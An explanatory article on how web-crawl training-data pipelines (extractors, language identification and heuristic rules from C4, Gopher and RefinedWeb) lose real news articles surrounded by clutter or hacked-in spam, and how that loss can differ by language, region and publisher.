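# How web-text quality filters treat real articles surrounded by spam, and whose content they remove

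## How a web page becomes training text, and where a real article can be lost

Large language models learn from text, most of it from web pages. Developers who publish their training data usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, produces a monthly archive of roughly two to three billion addresses, according to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026).

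A raw crawl contains shop listings, error pages, spam and many duplicates, and even a good page contains boilerplate, meaning menus, cookie notices, footers and lists of links. So developers run automatic filters that remove most of the crawl. For its open model *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI started with 252.6 billion documents and ended with 9.7 billion, less than 4%.

Most of what such filters discard is probably no loss. Mixed pages, which combine a real article with a substantial amount of boilerplate or spam, are harder to handle. Filtering can extract the article, keep it along with the spam or boilerplate, or delete both. Pages from some countries, languages and publishers are messier than others, so filters may delete more of them. The usual measure is the removal rate, the share of a group's pages that a filter deletes.

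### One page, from crawl to dataset

In an invented example, a small English-language newspaper in Indonesia publishes a 600-word report on a dispute over a dam. The page also contains a menu, two advertisements, a box of related stories and a dozen readers' comments. Someone has also hacked the site and added a block of gambling links that readers cannot see.

**Crawling** is the first step at which a page can be lost. The newspaper can turn crawlers away with a robots.txt file, a public list of which crawlers may fetch what. Common Crawl also favours sites that are close to many others in the web's network of links, as *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) explains, which puts a small newspaper at a disadvantage. The crawler does not open pages in a browser, so the archive holds little of the text that pages load through scripts, as He and Govindan (2026) found in *DeGenTWeb*.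 In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a standard extraction tool recovered at least 500 characters of main text from only 58% of 194.9 billion archived page captures.

**Site blocking** removes pages based only on their address. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, combined blocklists covering 4.6 million domains to target fraudulent, adult and gambling sites. They found that commonly used lists wrongly included popular blogging platforms. If a list-maker had noticed the gambling links and added the newspaper's domain, this step would remove the dam report and everything else the newspaper had published.

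**Extraction** turns the page's HTML code into plain text. A program called an extractor returns what it classifies as the main text. Ideally it returns only the 600 words, but it often includes some menu items, comments or links. It can also pick up the gambling block, which is invisible on screen but present in the code.

**Language identification** labels the text's language and attaches a score, and a filter removes pages that score below a set threshold. Penedo and colleagues dropped pages whose top language scored below 0.65, while *CuraWeb* (2026), a newer English dataset, keeps pages that score above 0.5 for English. If leftover Indonesian gambling terms lowered the dam report's English score to 0.6, the older filter would remove it but the newer one would keep it.

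**Heuristic rules** are hand-written tests for things like length, symbols and repeated lines. The Olmo 3 pipeline removes the whole page if it has heavy internal repetition or common spam phrases. A page with thirty gambling links that repeat the same few words is likely to fail both tests.

**A quality classifier**, a trained model, then scores the page by how closely it resembles text that the developers chose as good. For Olmo 3, the good examples were mainly explanatory answers and chatbot conversations, and a local news report may not look much like either.

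**Deduplication** deletes pages or passages that repeat others in the dataset. If a news agency supplied the dam report to forty papers, at most a few copies survive.

Descriptions of the process usually list the steps in that order, but real pipelines change it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that rules commonly come near the start, but describes a pipeline that removes exact duplicates first. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), on a Hindi dataset, follows the usual order more closely.

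| Dataset | Order of the main steps after crawling |
|---|---|
| RefinedWeb (Penedo and colleagues) | site blocking, extraction, language identification, rules, deduplication; no quality classifier |
| Hindi dataset (*Raising Bars, Not Parameters*) | site blocking, extraction, language identification, rules, deduplication, quality classifier |
| *Olmo 3* | extraction, site blocking, rules, language identification, further rules, deduplication, quality classifier |
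| *CuraWeb* | extraction, language identification, exact deduplication, site blocking, then cleaning, further deduplication and selection |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | extraction, exact deduplication, near-duplicate removal, rules, quality classifiers |

Every pipeline here that names a quality classifier applies it after deduplication. The order of steps also affects what a removal rate means, because each rate is a share of the pages that reached that step. "The rules removed 30%" therefore means different things in different pipelines.

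### Cutting a line or discarding the page

Some filters work on lines and others on whole pages, which is one of the most important differences for a mixed page. If the extractor returns the 600-word dam report plus 40 words of leftover page text, such as share buttons and "3 likes", a line filter deletes the 40 words and keeps the report.

RefinedWeb has such a filter, but it discards the whole document if the corrections would remove more than 5% of it. A 600-word report with 40 words of debris is lost, because the debris makes up 6.25% of the words on the page. With ten fewer words of button text, the figure would be 4.8% and the report would be kept. The rule is defensible if heavy debris is a sign of a worthless page and there are plenty of other pages to use, but it is a poor way to treat a real article that happens to be surrounded by debris.

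Newer cleaning methods are more reluctant to discard whole pages. *UltraX* (2026) has a language model edit pages line by line, instructs it that "over-deletion is worse than under-deletion", and lets it delete a whole page only if nothing in it has informational value. *ReScraper* (2026) reassesses pages that look worthless, on a scale where basic information on a real topic earns a point even when surrounded by advertising. On its data, it keeps 27% of pages unchanged, removes some noise from 19%, rewrites 30% and discards 25%. The dam report would have a decent chance of surviving under either system. But pipelines like Olmo 3's still discard whole pages for length, symbols, repetition and spam phrases.

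### Four kinds of mixed page

The most common kind is surely ordinary site clutter, where a real article on a legitimate site is surrounded by too many menus, advertisements and comments. Nobody has done anything wrong, and the article is as valuable as it would be on a cleaner page.

A second kind is the legitimate site that attackers have hacked to carry spam. The soundest measurement is from 2016. *Seeking Nonsense, Looking for Trouble*, by Liao, Yuan and colleagues, searched about 100,000 site names under restricted domains such as .gov and .edu for terms that clash with what such sites normally publish, like casino or cheap-drug advertising on a university's pages. Around 3% of .gov domains, 3% of .edu domains and 2% of 62,667 Chinese government domains carried injected material, often promoting gambling or pharmacies. These are shares of domains with at least some injected content,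 not shares of pages. The method caught over 90% of infections, and 1.5% of its detections were false. One gambling campaign had reached 188 Chinese universities and 510 Chinese government agencies.

A more recent study, *Just Dork and Crawl* (Zagi, Digdo and Shalannanda, 2025), confirmed gambling spam on 346 pages across 147 Indonesian sites in one month, mostly university and government sites. On 51.7% of the pages, the attackers had used a styling instruction that hides text from readers but leaves it in the code for crawlers, the same trick as on the invented newspaper page. *Adult Supervision*, by the security company UpGuard, lists 1,799 government and education domains named in takedown requests over adult content between 2011 and May 2026. Neither source estimates the chance that a given page is infected, and neither covers news sites as a group.

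Attackers sometimes put spam on separate pages of a hijacked site and leave the real article unchanged. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) describes attackers who generate new spam pages and change the site's settings to steer crawlers towards them and away from the real content. The article may still be lost because the crawler misses it or because the domain ends up on a blocklist.

A real article can also be lost when someone copies it onto a spam site. *Widespread gov.br Subdomain Abuse*, a report from the security vendor Hunt.io, describes hijacked Brazilian government addresses where software stitched news text into fake pages for search engines, while human visitors landed on gambling or scam sites. Deleting a copy does no harm if the original survives, but it may not. The Olmo 3 pipeline keeps only the most recently crawled page from each group of near-identical pages.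 If that page is the spam copy, the pipeline has already removed the original by the time the quality classifier gives the copy a low score.

The last kind is a network of sites that republishes state media. State-affiliated content is text that a government, or media it controls, produces, scripts or directs, wherever it appears. A developer may want to remove this text because of its source, even if the page is tidy. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents a multilingual model, blocks domains that spread Russian state-controlled propaganda. A blocklist covers only the domains on it, so the same article on an unlisted site goes on to the later steps, which keep or remove it based on clutter, language and style rather than who wrote it.

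### Three causes of unequal loss

Suppose an auditor finds that a dataset contains surprisingly little from some country or political camp. Biased filtering is one explanation among several.

Some pages are never crawled. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets. Of the outlets that a media-rating site classes as neutral, 58.0% disallowed OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for both OpenAI's crawler and Common Crawl's. It found that 40–50% of reputable news sites restrict major AI crawlers other than OpenAI's, including Common Crawl's, while fewer than 10% of misinformation sites disallow any. Common Crawl may also miss pages in other languages. Its machines are in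 the United States, so some sites may serve them English pages by default, as *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) notes.

Opting out of crawling can greatly change which outlets appear in training text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages from state and public media in FineWeb, a widely used filtered version of Common Crawl. Among the English pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They attribute the last jump, which began in 2024, to independent outlets opting out of crawling, which would raise that share even if no filter preferred state media.

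Some groups' pages carry more clutter than others'. For *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) asked fluent speakers to read random samples from an open dataset covering almost 200 languages and mark texts with stray menu items, truncated passages and similar debris. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of texts marked ranged from 0–3% for German to 47–61% for Japanese, with Chinese at 0–5%, Yoruba at 7–16%, Hindi at 20–33% and English at 29–43%. These differences don't follow a simple divide between rich countries and the Global South (broadly Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and most of Asia and Oceania). The figures measure debris left after extraction and filtering, so they reflect how well the tools work in each language as well as how messy the sites are. Annotators' standards also varied. On the related question of unnatural text, one Czech reader flagged 34%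 of texts and another flagged 1%.

Some filters also treat equally cluttered pages differently depending on their language. Penedo and colleagues warn that rules written for English can delete too much when developers apply them unchanged to other languages. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* reports that quality classifiers trained on English score non-English sites very differently from English ones, though not always lower.

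The second and third causes are easy to confuse, as an invented example shows. A rule removes 60% of cluttered pages and 20% of clean pages, wherever they come from. In one region 20% of pages are cluttered, and in another 50% are.

- First region: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28% removed.
- Second region: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% removed.

The gap is 12 percentage points, even though the same rule applies to both regions. If the rule were harsher in the second region and removed 70% of its cluttered pages, the loss there would rise to 45% and the gap to 17 points. Clutter would account for 12 of those points and unequal treatment for 5, but an auditor who had only the totals could not separate the two. The auditor would need to compare the regions separately for cluttered pages and for clean ones.

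These rates leave out pages that were never crawled. If half of the second region's pages never entered the archive, the identical rule would still remove 40% of the rest, but only 30 of every 100 pages published there would reach the dataset.

### What auditors measure in place of viewpoint

People usually want to know whether filtering removes some opinions more than others. Audits mostly measure language, dialect, region, topic or publisher instead, because those labels are easy to obtain. Software can assign a language or a topic to millions of pages, and a web address often identifies the publisher and sometimes the country. Identifying a viewpoint requires judging what each text argues.

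Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, attempted to measure political leaning in training data directly. In a sample of 473,837 documents from Olmo 3's training data, their classifier labelled 3.84% left-leaning and 2.17% right-leaning. The labelling is difficult even for people. When two annotators judged documents' stances on eight policy issues, their agreement averaged 0.655 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Left and right are also crude categories, as the researchers acknowledge, and are little help with a dispute like the one between Russia and Ukraine over Crimea. The bigger limitation here is that they sampled only pages the filters had kept. Without the discarded pages, it is impossible to calculate a removal rate for either side or to tell whether the imbalance came from the web, the crawl or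 the filters.

Language, dialect and region are easier to label, but each misses something. A language label groups governments with their critics. Li and colleagues found that 17.8% of FineWeb's Uyghur pages come from state and public media, and that 58.5% of those pages come from controlled outlets and the rest from other outlets. Dialect is evidence of who wrote a text, but people who share a dialect disagree about politics. Region labels usually rely on the web address, but anyone in the world can register a .com domain, and an exile newspaper may publish on a different continent from its readers.

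Filtering by topic has the same weakness, but more severely, because both sides of an argument share a topic. To keep out propaganda, the TildeOpen team sorted Russian-language text into 200 clusters and removed those with keywords on geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues. But a cluster about the war will also contain Russian-language reporting that contradicts the Kremlin.

Publisher is probably the closest proxy for viewpoint in the case of state media, but it is still imperfect, since even a state broadcaster's football results count as state media. Labels also change. In 2025, the database that Li and colleagues used reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. This alone changed American state media in their English data from entirely independent to 58.3% controlled, including articles from years before the reclassification.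 And because they matched pages by domain, their count leaves out copies of an outlet's articles republished on other sites.

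## Separating the article from the rest of the page

Extraction comes before almost every other filter, so later steps work only on the extractor's output. As the previous section showed, clutter that an extractor leaves in can cause a later rule to delete the whole page. An extractor can also remove part of the article.

### Raw HTML and ready-made text

Common Crawl publishes its archive in several formats, including WARC and WET. A WARC file holds each page's HTML as the server sent it. A WET file holds only the plain text that Common Crawl has extracted from the HTML, which saves developers a lot of work. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of several older datasets, including C4, RedPajama and Dolma, started from WET files.

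The conversion to WET strips out code and images but doesn't try to identify the article. Menu items are ordinary text in the HTML, so they go into the file too. A thread in Common Crawl's discussion group, Josh's *WET files don't seem to contain target URL's data* (2021), reproduces the start of one record from Reddit. In it, "jump to content", "my subreddits", "edit subscriptions" and a list of other forums follow the title.

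*DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM dataset, compared the formats on about 900,000 pages. WET text was on average at least twice as long as the text from either of two extractors, and it included many extra navigation bars, notices and copyright lines. In *Cleaner Pretraining Corpus Curation with Neural Web Scraping*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a simple converter that keeps nearly everything and found that only 41% of the pieces it kept were main content. A small model trained on its output averaged 31.8% across eight benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for the same model trained on text from the extractor trafilatura.

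Most developers of newer datasets therefore go back to the WARC files and run their own extractor. RefinedWeb and FineWeb use trafilatura, DCLM uses resiliparse, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC uses jusText.

### How jusText classifies a block

jusText is the easiest of the three to follow by hand. Its developers designed it to keep mainly full sentences, according to PyPI's *jusText* page. The default limits below come from docs.rs' *justext 0.1.1*, the documentation of a version in another programming language.

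1. **Blocks.** The program splits the page wherever the HTML starts a new paragraph, heading, list item or similar unit.
2. **Link density.** If more than 20% of a block's characters are inside links, the block is boilerplate.
3. **Length.** A block of fewer than 70 characters is too short to classify alone, so the program sets it aside.
4. **Common words.** For the remaining blocks, the program calculates what share of the words are on a list of very common ones, such as "the", "of" and "is". Sentences need these words, while menus and advertisements mostly do without them. A block with more than 200 characters and a share of at least 32% is good. A shorter block with a similar share is "near-good". Below 30%, it is boilerplate.
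5. **Neighbours.** A second pass settles the doubtful cases. A near-good block stays unless the nearest clearly classified blocks on both sides are boilerplate. A short block between two good ones also stays.

On the invented newspaper page from the previous section, a typical paragraph of the dam report might have 58 words, of which 23 (40%) are common, so jusText keeps it. It removes the menu and the hidden gambling block because they are all links, although it does not detect that the block is hidden. Spam written as paragraphs of normal prose would probably pass, because jusText does not identify where on the page the article is, as the documentation of turbohtml, a rival tool, points out. Long reader comments would pass for the same reason.

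### How trafilatura and resiliparse differ

trafilatura first looks for the part of the HTML that seems to contain the article. It also strips elements that sites label as navigation, sidebars or footers. If the result looks poor, it can fall back on other tools, including jusText. The source code of Trafilatura accepts jusText's version only if the text it would replace is at most three times as long.

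resiliparse relies on a few simple rules about tags and names, and its developers built it for speed. In the *DataComp-LM* comparison it ran about eight times as fast as trafilatura and kept about 10% more text.

Some of that extra text is clutter. Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, tested 13 extractors on 1,497 recent pages, checking whether each output contained short phrases from the main text and from the boilerplate. resiliparse returned 74.5% of the wanted phrases and 22.8% of the unwanted ones, while trafilatura returned 69.5% and 6.6%. (Foley also develops a competing extractor, which came first in the overall ranking.)

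Studies usually combine the two kinds of error in an F1 score. Precision is the share of the extracted text that belongs to the article, recall is the share of the article that the extractor found, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). On mixed pages, extractors with the same F1 can have different effects on what survives later filtering. If one extractor returns all 600 words of an article plus 200 words of clutter, and another returns 450 words of the article and no clutter, both have an F1 of 0.86. But a later test for clutter may reject the first output entirely, while the second is missing a quarter of the article but will probably pass.

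The tools can produce very different results when a short article appears under a long list of links. For example, a page might have a list of 120 linked headlines, then a news brief of four paragraphs of about 150 characters each, then a footer. The brief would have about 100 words and the headlines about 720.

| Method | Linked headlines | The brief |
|---|---|---|
| WET | Keeps them all | Keeps it |
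| jusText | Removes them | Probably removes it |
| trafilatura | Probably removes them, especially if the site labels them as navigation | Probably keeps it |
| resiliparse | May keep many of them if the site does not label them | Probably keeps it |

jusText does badly because every paragraph of the brief is only near-good, and the nearest clearly classified blocks on both sides are boilerplate. A single paragraph of more than 200 characters would save the other three. With WET, the brief survives this step but makes up only 12% of the extracted text, so it is in danger from every rule that follows.

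### Extraction outside English

The common-word test needs a separate word list for each language. jusText has many, including lists for Swahili, Tagalog, Tamil, Urdu and Yoruba. But jusText needs the language as an input, so a pipeline that uses it must first identify the language from the raw page. *The Pile* (2021), an early open dataset, did this.

If the gambling text on the newspaper page led the software to mislabel the page as Indonesian, jusText would delete every paragraph of the dam report. Hardly any of the report's English words are on the Indonesian list, so its common-word share would fall to nearly zero.

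Even with the right list, jusText can work poorly outside English. *The Pile* reports that it worked less well in other languages because many of its settings suit English, and that it could not handle Chinese or Japanese at all because they do not put spaces between words. *The Pile* therefore kept its Common Crawl data English-only. The length limits are also stricter for Chinese. A Chinese sentence uses far fewer characters than its English translation, so a 200-character minimum requires a much longer paragraph.

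Xu and colleagues measured F1 by language, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Extractor | English | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jusText | 22.2 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| trafilatura | 61.1 | 62.1 | 63.3 | 67.1 |

The Spanish result is odd, because Spanish puts spaces between words and jusText has a Spanish stopword list. My best explanation is that the test used the English list for every language. If so, the figures show what a multilingual pipeline would lose by not switching lists, rather than the best jusText can do. Extraction outside English need not be poor, since trafilatura's scores barely vary between languages.

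Other tests gave less clear results. *Don't read, just look* (2021) tested extractors on pages from Korea, Japan, China, France, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Russia. Most extractors' scores fluctuated outside English, but scores on French, Indonesian and Russian pages were close to those on English pages. *Author Unknown* (2024) measured how well tools find the author's name, not the article. It found that no tool did well in every language tested, which included Chinese, Greek, Russian and Urdu. None of these tests reports an article-text score for Swahili, Tamil or Yoruba.

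### The same pages through three extractors

Models trained on the output of different extractors get similar scores on standard tests, but Li, Gardner and colleagues found that the sets of pages behind those scores can be very different. They extracted text from the HTML behind the English-language DCLM dataset three times, with resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText. They then put each version through the same filtering and deduplication, including a quality classifier that kept the top 11% of pages.

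Of the pages that survived in at least one version, 61% survived in only one. The HTML and the later filters were the same each time, so the different results came from differences in the extracted text. For instance, leftover menu items can push a page over a limit on repetition, and missing paragraphs can make it too short or change its quality score.

Some of these pages only appear to be lost, because deduplication might keep one of two near-copies in one version and the other in another. To check, the researchers combined the three versions and deduplicated again. This removed only 7–8% of the tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure training text), so duplicates explain a small part of the result.

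The differences also cluster by website. The researchers pooled the surviving pages from all three versions and looked at domains with at least 50 of them. On 26.7% of these domains, a single extractor supplied at least 60% of the pages, and on 7.6% it supplied at least 80%. An equal split would be about a third each. A newspaper whose page design suits only trafilatura could therefore be well represented in FineWeb and almost absent from DCLM.

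Combining the three versions recovers many of the lost pages:

| Data | Tokens | CORE_V2 score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse only, top 11% | 386 billion | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| resiliparse only, top 18% | 650 billion | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| All three, top 11% of each | 565 billion | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| All three, top 11% for resiliparse and 15% for the others | 662 billion | 47.6 | 50.8 |

The last row gives the study's headline figure, a 71% increase in tokens. Part of that increase comes from the looser cutoffs, since the gain with the same cutoff for all three extractors is 46%. After the second round of deduplication, the largest gain was 58%. Performance held steady on CORE_V2, a set of 22 tests, but fell by about two points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Small differences mean little, because a smaller model's CORE_V2 score varied by about a point when the researchers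 repeated its training. The comparison with the second row is more informative, because taking good pages from other extractors lowered the MMLU score less than accepting lower-ranked pages from one extractor.

The extra text helps most when there is little text. Using only a quarter of the smallest pool of raw pages, a model trained 15 times on each text from resiliparse's output scored 30.8 on CORE_V2, while one trained about nine times on each text in the combined data scored 33.5. A language with few web pages might benefit in the same way, but the experiments covered only English.

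Extractors also differ in what they keep from a page. jusText generally deletes tables, so it would remove a table of results from an election report. When pages rich in tables were added to the training data, models scored 11.9 on questions about tables if resiliparse had extracted those pages, 3.7 with trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText.

The study did not break the lost pages down by region or viewpoint, so its figures cannot show whether extractors create regional gaps. An extractor could create one on its own if it handles badly a page design that many newspapers in one country use.

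### Extractors that label blocks with a language model

Dripper and MinerU-HTML, two closely related systems from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, replace most of the hand-written rules with a small language model. *Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, and *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), named after the dataset built with MinerU-HTML, describes the second.

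Both systems first remove scripts, styling and obvious boilerplate, then divide the rest into blocks. In Dripper, this shrinks the average page from 44,590 tokens to 6,960. The 0.6-billion-parameter model labels each block "main" or "other", and the software then copies the "main" blocks from a fuller version of the page. These systems only select text, so they cannot add text that wasn't on the page, unlike ReScraper, which can rewrite it.

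Dripper's clean-up also removes elements that the HTML marks as hidden. This would remove the gambling block on the newspaper page if the page's own code hides it, but probably not if a separate stylesheet does.

The published F1 scores are higher than those of the older tools, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the test:

| Test | trafilatura | resiliparse | jusText | Learned extractor |
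|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebMainBench, all pages (Liu and colleagues) | 0.640 | 0.629 | 0.478 | 0.878 (Dripper) |
| WebMainBench, news articles (Liu and colleagues) | 0.833 | 0.768 | 0.565 | 0.957 (Dripper) |
| WebMainBench, all pages (Ma and colleagues) | 0.636 | 0.623 | not tested | 0.818 (MinerU-HTML) |
| Older benchmarks combined (Liu and colleagues) | 0.783 | 0.723 | 0.693 | 0.816 (Dripper) |
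| WCXB, all pages (Foley) | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.707 | 0.827 (MinerU-HTML) |
| WCXB, articles (Foley) | 0.924 | 0.871 | not given | 0.928 (MinerU-HTML) |

The large gains are on WebMainBench, which the same laboratory created. Its scoring is stricter than Foley's because it compares sequences of five words instead of single words. It also counts readers' comments as main content, so an extractor that returns only the dam report loses points. On Foley's articles, MinerU-HTML and trafilatura score almost the same. The benefit may be small for an ordinary news page, but it is larger for forums, where Foley's scores were 0.794 and 0.575.

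Better extraction still seems to help overall. Ma and colleagues processed the same crawl with MinerU-HTML and with trafilatura, then applied identical filters, which left 372 billion tokens from MinerU-HTML and 317 billion from trafilatura. Models trained on equal amounts of each averaged 50.8% with MinerU-HTML and 49.7% with trafilatura across 13 benchmarks. A language model that compared pairs of extracted texts chose MinerU-HTML's version 72% of the time. In some cases, though, MinerU-HTML missed parts of the article that trafilatura had kept.

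Computing time is the main obstacle. In Foley's test, MinerU-HTML took 1,570 milliseconds per page on a specialized processor, compared with 97 for trafilatura and 28 for resiliparse on an ordinary computer. To process whole crawls, Ma and colleagues group pages from the same site that share a layout, run the model on one page per group, and turn its decisions into rules for the rest of the group. The model then runs on only 0.4% of pages. But one wrong decision can affect thousands of pages, and a rule learned from a clean page may fail to remove spam that attackers later inject into another page.

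Neither system can help when a page loads its text by script, which also keeps some propaganda sites out of datasets.

The published results also don't show how well these extractors work across languages. WebMainBench includes 46 languages, but 85% of its pages are in English and 9% in Chinese, and Liu and colleagues don't report scores by language. Dripper's training pages were split almost evenly between English and Chinese, with only about 5% in other languages.

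## Rules that count clutter, symbols and repetition

After converting a page to plain text, most pipelines apply heuristic rules, which require little enough compute to run on billions of pages. The rules ignore the text's subject and count leftover clutter along with the article.

### The rules of C4, Gopher and RefinedWeb

Most of the rules still in use come from three projects. Google researchers wrote the first set for C4, a dataset from 2019. In 2021, DeepMind wrote rules for the training data of its language model Gopher. Some papers call these the MassiveWeb rules, after the dataset DeepMind made with them. For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues adopted Gopher's rules and added a step that cleans up individual lines.

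| Rules | Reason for deletion | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | A line does not end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark | The line |
| C4 | A line has fewer than five words | The line |
| C4 | A page has fewer than three sentences left, a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or a banned word | The page |
| Gopher | A page has fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words | The page |
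| Gopher | A page has more than one hash sign or ellipsis for every ten words, or fewer than 80% of its words contain a letter | The page |
| Gopher | A page has fewer than two of eight very common words, such as "the" and "of" | The page |
| Gopher | Too many lines are bullet points or end in an ellipsis | The page |
| Gopher | More than 30% of lines repeat earlier ones, or repeated phrases make up too much of the text | The page |
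| RefinedWeb | A line is mostly capitals, only digits, a single word, or a counter such as "3 likes" | The line |
| RefinedWeb | A line of up to ten words contains a phrase such as "sign-in", "read more" or "items in cart" | Part of the line |
| RefinedWeb | The flagged lines hold more than 5% of the page's words | The page |

C4's punctuation rule works quite well on mixed pages. Menus and buttons rarely end in a full stop, while paragraphs nearly always do, so the rule would strip the menu from the invented Indonesian newspaper page and leave the dam report almost intact. It would also delete the report's headline and any subheadings, lists or tables.

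Gopher's rules keep or delete whole pages, and the limit on repeated lines is especially risky for hacked pages. Suppose the extractor returns the dam report's 12 paragraphs and 30 identical two-word gambling links, with each paragraph and each link on its own line. The links are only 9% of the words, but 29 of the 42 lines (69%) repeat an earlier line, so the rule deletes the page. The page would pass this test if the links were all on one line.

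Gopher's rules have lasted best. FineWeb applies them along with C4's rules and some of its own, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026). Olmo 3's pipeline still tests length, symbols and repetition. DCLM's first cleaning stage tries to reproduce RefinedWeb's rules, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). Some newer projects have loosened the limits. *CuraWeb*, for example, drops five of the usual rules, raises the permitted ratio of symbols to words from 0.1 to 0.38, and lowers the required share of alphabetic text from 80% to 26%.

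C4's punctuation rule deletes individual lines, but later versions can delete the whole page, which is worse for pages that mix real text with clutter. The older Dolma dataset deletes a page if the rule would remove more than half its lines, and FineWeb has a similar page-level test. A page with many short menu lines and a few long paragraphs can easily fail, even if most of its words are in the paragraphs. He and Govindan, who needed clean text for their study of AI-generated sites, found that Dolma's version removed many valid texts because of boilerplate, so they went back to deleting only the lines.

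### RefinedWeb's 5% limit

RefinedWeb's line clean-up would be the gentlest of these rules if it removed only lines, but it can also remove the whole article. As the dam report showed, 40 flagged words are enough to get a 600-word article removed, although it would survive with 25 (4.0%).

Because the limit is a percentage, short articles are much more vulnerable to removal than long ones. A page can have one flagged word for every 19 words of the article. That allows 157 flagged words around a 3,000-word essay but only 7 around a 150-word news brief, though the site may put the same share buttons on both pages. If the site's template adds 25 flagged words to every page, RefinedWeb removes every article with fewer than 475 words.

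Some flagged lines are real content. Headlines in capitals, one-word subheadings and election results listed one figure per line all count towards the 5%.

Penedo and colleagues report how much of the crawl survived each stage:

| After this stage | Share of the crawl left |
|---|---|
| Site blocking, extraction and language identification | 48% |
| Heuristic rules | 23% |
| Deduplication | About a tenth |

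The first drop says little about clutter, since most of those pages were simply not in English. The rules then removed about half of what reached them. Much of that was surely junk, such as machine-generated lists of keywords. (The figure for the last stage is less exact, because the researchers switched from counting pages to counting tokens along the way.)

### Real news pages that fail

*Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on mixed news pages. It describes a dataset of European Portuguese built from Portugal's national web archive using Gopher's and FineWeb's rules. On pages crawled in 2015, mainly from news media, frequently updated sites and public bodies, the researchers tried deleting lines with fewer than ten letters and all but one copy of each repeated line before applying any rules.

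Removing short lines and repeated lines, without changing the articles themselves, raised the share of pages that passed the rules from 47.2% to 56.7%. Removing the short lines increased the number of pages kept from 9.19 million to 9.92 million, and removing the repeated lines as well increased it to 10.94 million, a total gain of 19%. The added pages included a report on a couple found dead in a car near Leiria, which had originally been followed by a string of page numbers, and a concert report whose text had appeared twice.

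Vinagre and colleagues say that the rescued pages are as good as the others, but their main evidence is that these pages passed the same rules. That is unsurprising after removing the lines that triggered those rules. The result does show that the order of steps matters, because a pipeline that cleans lines first can keep an article that the same rules would otherwise delete.

Even with this change, the researchers acknowledge that the pipeline deletes whole documents that are mostly high quality but contain small amounts of low-quality text. They accepted this loss to keep noise out of the training data, and suggest that filtering by sentence or paragraph could recover the lost text but would make the pipeline more complex. They don't estimate how many documents the pipeline deletes this way.

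Their examples of correct deletions are also revealing. Some are clearly worthless, such as a list of song titles and days of the week. Others are short but real news items:

- An item about a cinema festival had too little alphabetic text. It was two sentences long and gave the dates, the expected attendance and the ticket price.
- An item about Windows 10 repeated too many phrases, because a "read more" link restated the news in the sentence above it.
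- A death notice had too few common words. It consisted mostly of names.

None of these would teach a model much, and the researchers present them as harmful to the dataset. But the rules would treat a more important text with the same features the same way.

Another of their tests suggests that the losses are modest. They let pages skip the rules if a trained quality classifier rated them highly, and ended up with only 0.4% more pages. The rules may delete few really good pages, or the classifier may have given good articles low scores because of the same clutter.

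Readers' comments are another common source of extra text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that about 7% of extracted pages with ordinary comments passed all the filters in Olmo 3's open pipeline, including its English and quality filters.

### Are simple rules more neutral?

Penedo and colleagues chose simple rules over trained filters partly to avoid bias. They cite earlier research in which filtering removed too much text by or about minorities. The only trained model they used was for language identification, and they blocked adult sites by web address instead of by content.

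Counting rules have considerable advantages. A rule that counts line endings will treat two essays alike if they have the same layout and similar sentences, even if their conclusions are opposite. Anyone can also read the rule and work out why a page failed, whereas nobody can easily tell which features of its examples a trained classifier has picked up.

But authors with different things to say often write in different formats. Suppose a human rights group publishes a list of 200 detained people, and the government publishes a statement denying the arrests. Gopher's rules would probably delete the list because it has hardly any sentences or common words, which is also why they deleted the Portuguese death notice. The government's statement would pass because it is ordinary prose.

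The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the AI company Reflection, says that Gopher's standard thresholds remove a lot of good technical writing. Reflection applied them to the web pages on science, code and mathematics that it had selected for its model, and found that they would have removed 80–88% of the text in each subject, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. Formulas and code are full of symbols and short lines, so they fail rules written for ordinary prose. The percentages may be this high partly because Reflection's extractor preserves formulas and code that other extractors often drop.

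Reflection replaced the standard rules with separate ones for each subject. A language model scored thousands of sample pages from 0 to 4, and the team searched for rules that raised the average score while removing as little text as possible. It ranked them by a measure called filter efficiency:

efficiency = (average score of the kept text − average score of all the text) / share of the text removed

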